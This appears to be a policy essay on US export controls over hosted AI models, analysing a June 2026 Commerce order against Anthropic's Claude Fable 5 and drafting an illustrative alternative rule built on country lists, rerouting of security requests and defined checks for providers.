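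A rule that controls only model weights is the easiest to follow. Few people handle the weights of a closed model, and the developer knows who they are. Customers could keep using the hosted model, so there would be almost no overblocking. But a foreign spy could also ask the hosted model for an exploit, because that doesn't require access to the weights.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a US control category, 4E091, for the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. In May 2025, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The Harvard Law Review essay dates the rescission to that month, but the formal rescission came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the chip rule that took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster lists 4E091 among the parts it removed.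 The weights control was therefore still in the regulations during the June shutdown.

A rule on hosted use covers more of what governments worry about. The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce clear power to write one by adding remote access to the activities it can license and penalise. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It then went to the Senate banking committee and had not become law by mid-November, when the law firm WilmerHale reviewed it in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

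The bill would settle the argument about legal authority but would not make nationality easier to check. The House-passed text defines remote access as access "by a foreign person through a network connection" from a different location than the item. An Indian engineer in San Francisco who uses a server in Virginia seems to fit that definition. If Commerce used the new power to reissue the June order, Anthropic would again have to check her nationality.

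Commerce restricted remote access to chips before the Senate acted on the bill. WilmerHale points out that Commerce had backed the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. Commerce does not appear to have published any rule or guidance on access to AI models since it lifted the June controls.

The remaining possibility is to control an ability, such as writing working exploits for well-defended systems. In an analysis on Mondaq, Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could work out which technical measures matter and publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category for items that Commerce wants to control before settling on a permanent classification. Each entry lapses after a year unless Commerce renews it. In 2020 Commerce used the category for a narrow type of AI software that analyses satellite images.

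A published test would apply to every developer, and each could check a model against it before launch. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick in an 18 June letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and whether Commerce had evaluated them all against the same standard. A published test would also force Commerce to address those questions. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could find the same flaws, a test strict enough to catch Fable 5 on those grounds would have caught its competitors as well.

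Choosing the test is difficult. The Commerce Department can measure a chip by adding up its processing performance, but a model's hacking score depends on the tasks, the tools it has and how hard the testers try. A low threshold covers ordinary programming assistants, but a dangerous model may pass if the threshold is high.

### Which people and companies?

US encryption rules offer a close precedent, because they also cover tools for breaking into networks. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's licensing chart, a seller of network penetration tools needs a licence to supply government users outside a list of mostly allied countries, or any customer in a few heavily restricted countries. A private security firm in Brazil falls into neither group. The seller has to know where the customer is and whether it is part of a government, and can usually find out both without checking anyone's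 passport.

The encryption rules do contain a narrow nationality test. According to LegalFix's copy of *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, the main exemption from licensing does not cover releasing source code or technology to nationals of those few restricted countries. People who receive source code are mostly colleagues and contractors, whose employers can ask about their status, while ordinary users of the software are not asked.

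In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal counted anyone located in the United States as a US person, regardless of nationality. The Indian engineer would have been a US person under that proposal but a foreign person under the June order. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the proposal.

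In the earlier illustration of a model with 100 million users, up to 1 million foreign persons living in the United States got past the location, phone and card checks. All of them count as leakage under the June definition, but none would under the 2024 definition. Measured leakage would fall only because the rule would no longer cover these people, and a Russian agent in New York could use the model as easily as before.

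A rule based on listed countries shrinks the problem further. Suppose 2 million of the 100 million users are in those countries, and location and billing checks miss 5% of them while wrongly blocking 0.5% of everyone else. Then 100,000 covered users get in and 490,000 permitted users lose access. On the same figures, the June shutdown cut off 20 million US persons. The 100,000 who get in are still a lot of people, and they would include most of those with a serious reason to hide.

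A short list of countries would also help foreign customers trust American models. After the June order, a buyer in an allied country could reasonably conclude that any American model might suddenly become unavailable. A published list would let that buyer judge the risk but would not remove it, since more countries could be added later. The November chip rule, for example, added licence requirements for Brazil, Singapore and three other countries because of diversion, and allows the Commerce Secretary to add more.

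### How good does a check have to be?

A provider needs to know when it has done enough to comply. The encryption export rules set a standard for downloadable software. Offering controlled encryption software online to people abroad counts as an export unless the company "takes precautions adequate to prevent unauthorized transfer of such code" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). Those rules are now in section 734.17.

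As precautions, the company checks whether the requesting system's address suggests a foreign government, warns the user about the export restrictions, and gets an acknowledgement. A foreign government employee who used a private email address and clicked "I agree" could probably pass. Commerce dropped even this screening for retail products in its January 2000 amendments, which EPIC's *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control* reproduces.

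Commerce accepted those risks for software it could never recall once downloaded. A hosted model leaves more room for error, because the provider can close an account as soon as it finds a mistake. But most encryption software protects data, whereas officials feared that Fable 5 would help people attack computer systems, so a government could reasonably want more than a ticked box before allowing access.

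The November chip rule uses a different standard. A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will sell companies from restricted countries more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. To show that it lacked such knowledge, the supplier has to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, Commerce presumes that the supplier knew.

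That presumption addresses the obvious weakness of a knowledge test, which rewards companies for not investigating their customers. It works for a chip supplier with a few dozen data-centre customers, but applying it to a public chat service would bring back the June problem, because almost no user has given the provider enough information to rule out a violation. A rule for consumer services should instead list the checks and protect providers that make them. The 2024 cloud proposal similarly exempted companies with an approved programme to detect and deter abuse.

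Excusing honest errors would greatly reduce the provider's expected penalty. In the earlier example, 800,000 foreign users got past a filter and the expected penalty was $29.6 billion. If the provider were liable only for accounts that it left open after it had reason to know about them, and there were 50 such accounts, the expected penalty would fall to $1.85 million. The same 800,000 people would still have got in, but the provider could afford to keep the service running for everyone else.

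The Remote Access Security Act does not clearly offer this protection. Its definition covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", according to the bill text published by the U.S. Congress. Those words seem to describe how the access happens rather than how careful the provider was, so Commerce would still need to say which checks are enough.

The evidence a rule requires also affects how much privacy users give up. A citizenship rule pushes providers towards collecting passports, even from people who want help with routine tasks such as a spreadsheet. Providers can enforce a rule about countries mostly with the network addresses and billing details they already have.

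### Who should do the checking?

Universities and technology firms already sort people by nationality on a small scale. A laboratory that wants a foreign researcher to work with controlled technology may need a deemed-export licence for that person. It often also writes a technology control plan, which lists what the laboratory must protect, who may use it, and the locks, computer accounts and briefings that keep everyone else out. Most university research doesn't need such a plan, because the export rules exempt basic research that researchers are free to publish.

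A control plan produces very little overblocking, because the person who runs it can look up each colleague, and a foreign researcher can stay on the project if Commerce licenses her. Preventing leaks depends on team members following the rules, since an American member can still email a file to a friend abroad. This approach would have suited Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which had far too many users.

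For business customers, the employer is the natural party to check which workers qualify for access, but US law limits what it may do with that information. Section 1324b of title 8 of the US Code bars most employers from rejecting or dismissing workers because of their citizenship status. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many green-card holders. The law makes an exception where another law or regulation requires the discrimination, but export rules do not require a firm to hire only citizens.

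The two bodies of law are more compatible than they may seem, because the export regulations take their category of "protected individual" from section 1324b. An employer that removes only foreign persons from a restricted model therefore has a fairly strong legal position, while one that takes the simpler course of allowing only citizens does not. In 2023 General Motors settled a similar case with the Justice Department, which had accused the company of demanding extra documents from green-card holders when it combined its export checks with its hiring checks.

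A nationality check can do harm even when it is lawful. If a programming team depends on a model that an Indian member can't use, managers have a reason not to hire another Indian applicant, and laws against discrimination by national origin may apply. A rule based on country or ability avoids most of this harm because it gives employers no reason to ask about nationality.

People who use apps built on a model are harder to classify. The November chip rule also applies when a direct customer uses the chips to train or provide models for a company in a restricted country, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A rule for AI models could likewise require each reseller and app maker to check its own customers and report the results to its supplier.

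Every handover loses some information. Suppose a request passes through an employer, an app maker and a cloud company, and each fails to pass on a valid status for 5% of users. Only 0.95³, or about 86%, of permitted users reach the model with proof that they qualify. A provider that refuses everyone without proof would wrongly block the other 14%. If it admits users without proof, it also admits any covered user whose status went missing. A rule that bars known bad customers therefore suits long chains better than one that admits only known good ones.

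The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced on 26 June, would place fewer demands on companies in the chain. It would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse to Commerce voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). These reports could help to find covered users who already have access, but the bill would not require anyone to check customers before granting it.

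### How much warning, and when does it end?

Advance notice also has a drawback. In the earlier example, a model has 20 million users who are US persons and 80 million who are foreign. If the provider can verify 300,000 US persons a day and a citizenship rule takes effect at once, all 20 million lose access, and 11 million are still waiting after 30 days. With 30 days' notice, 9 million never lose access. But the 80 million foreign users keep the model for another month, which defeats the rule's purpose if the model is dangerous.

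Governments sometimes need to act within hours, and a rule that always waited for public comment would be useless against a new jailbreak. The speed of the response should depend on the risk. A provider can crudely reroute security requests the same evening, without knowing who sent them, and can block listed countries almost as fast. Tracing owners and changing contracts with app makers take weeks, so the order can allow more time for those steps.

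The chip rule makes some allowance of this kind. It took effect on publication, but shipments already in transit got 30 days to arrive, and data centres already selling large amounts of computing power to restricted companies got 90 days to obtain a licence. Commerce also kept the power to send is-informed letters about specified items.

The rule also shows why companies need notice. Commerce claims that some remote sales to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) objects that the 2023 rule did not expressly prohibit them, and that many companies had built businesses on the understanding that they were legal. WilmerHale describes the claim more narrowly, as covering cases such as a restricted company using more than half of a data centre's computing power. Even then, companies would have needed to know in 2023 that such sales were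 illegal to check for them.

An order also needs to say how it can be lifted. The Members of Congress asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to rescind the licence requirement, how long the decision would take and who would make it. They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the facts behind the order and had a chance to fix the fault. With published criteria, Anthropic's engineers would have known what the new classifier had to achieve. If officials worry that a detailed standard would reveal the weakness to attackers, they could give the technical part to the company in confidence.

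### The June order, rewritten

The paragraph below is an illustration of how these choices might fit together. No official or company has proposed it.

> Anthropic needs a licence before it lets anyone use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 from a country listed in section 744.22, or on behalf of an organisation controlled by companies based there. It needs no licence to serve other foreign persons if it sends all Fable 5 requests for security work to an older model, and offers Mythos 5 only to organisations that it has vetted and that record which staff use it. Anthropic must check users' network addresses, payers' billing countries and organisations' registered owners. Resellers and app makers must make the same checks on their own customers and confirm this to Anthropic. A company that makes these checks does not break this order by serving someone who gets past them, provided it had no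 reason to know, and closes the account and tells Commerce within 24 hours of finding out. The country blocks and rerouting begin within 12 hours, ownership checks within 30 days, and checks by resellers and app makers within 60 days. This order ends after 90 days unless Commerce renews it and publishes its reasons. It ends sooner if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation finds that new safeguards stop the reported bypass in at least 99% of tests.

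The next table compares its effect on a few users with what happened in June.

| User | June shutdown | Rewritten order |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Ohio | Lost Fable 5 | Keeps it, except for security work |
| Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco | Lost Fable 5 | Keeps it, except for security work |
| Vetted security team at a Canadian hospital | Lost both models | Keeps Mythos 5, and Fable 5 except for security work |
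| Dublin firm under Chinese control | Already barred by Anthropic | Barred once someone traces its owners |
| Developer in Shanghai with a disguised address | Lost any access he had | May get in until Anthropic notices |

Under the rewritten order, that last case is a known and accepted risk, as is a Russian officer who sets up a front company in Lisbon. He could use Fable 5 for translation and planning, and might get an occasional answer about hacking when the rerouting fails. If he talked his way onto a vetted team, he could do much more harm with Mythos 5. Commerce could not fine Anthropic for any of this if the company had made its checks and acted promptly.

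In one way the rewritten order is stricter, because it also stops Americans from using Fable 5 for security work. That would hurt defenders without access to Mythos 5. If 2% of requests concerned security, rerouting would weaken the answers to those 2%, whereas the shutdown blocked every request. A crude filter would also catch some ordinary programming requests.

Critics could fairly object that Anthropic was already doing much of this in June, through its country and ownership bans and its classifiers. The order adds a much blunter filter for the emergency, a duty to report leaks, checks by other companies in the chain, and a test for returning to normal. If officials thought that no filter could be trusted even for a few days, they would still need the power to take the model offline for everyone.

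Like Lutnick's order, the rewritten order treats use of a hosted model as something that Commerce can license. Its legal basis would be much stronger if Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act first.
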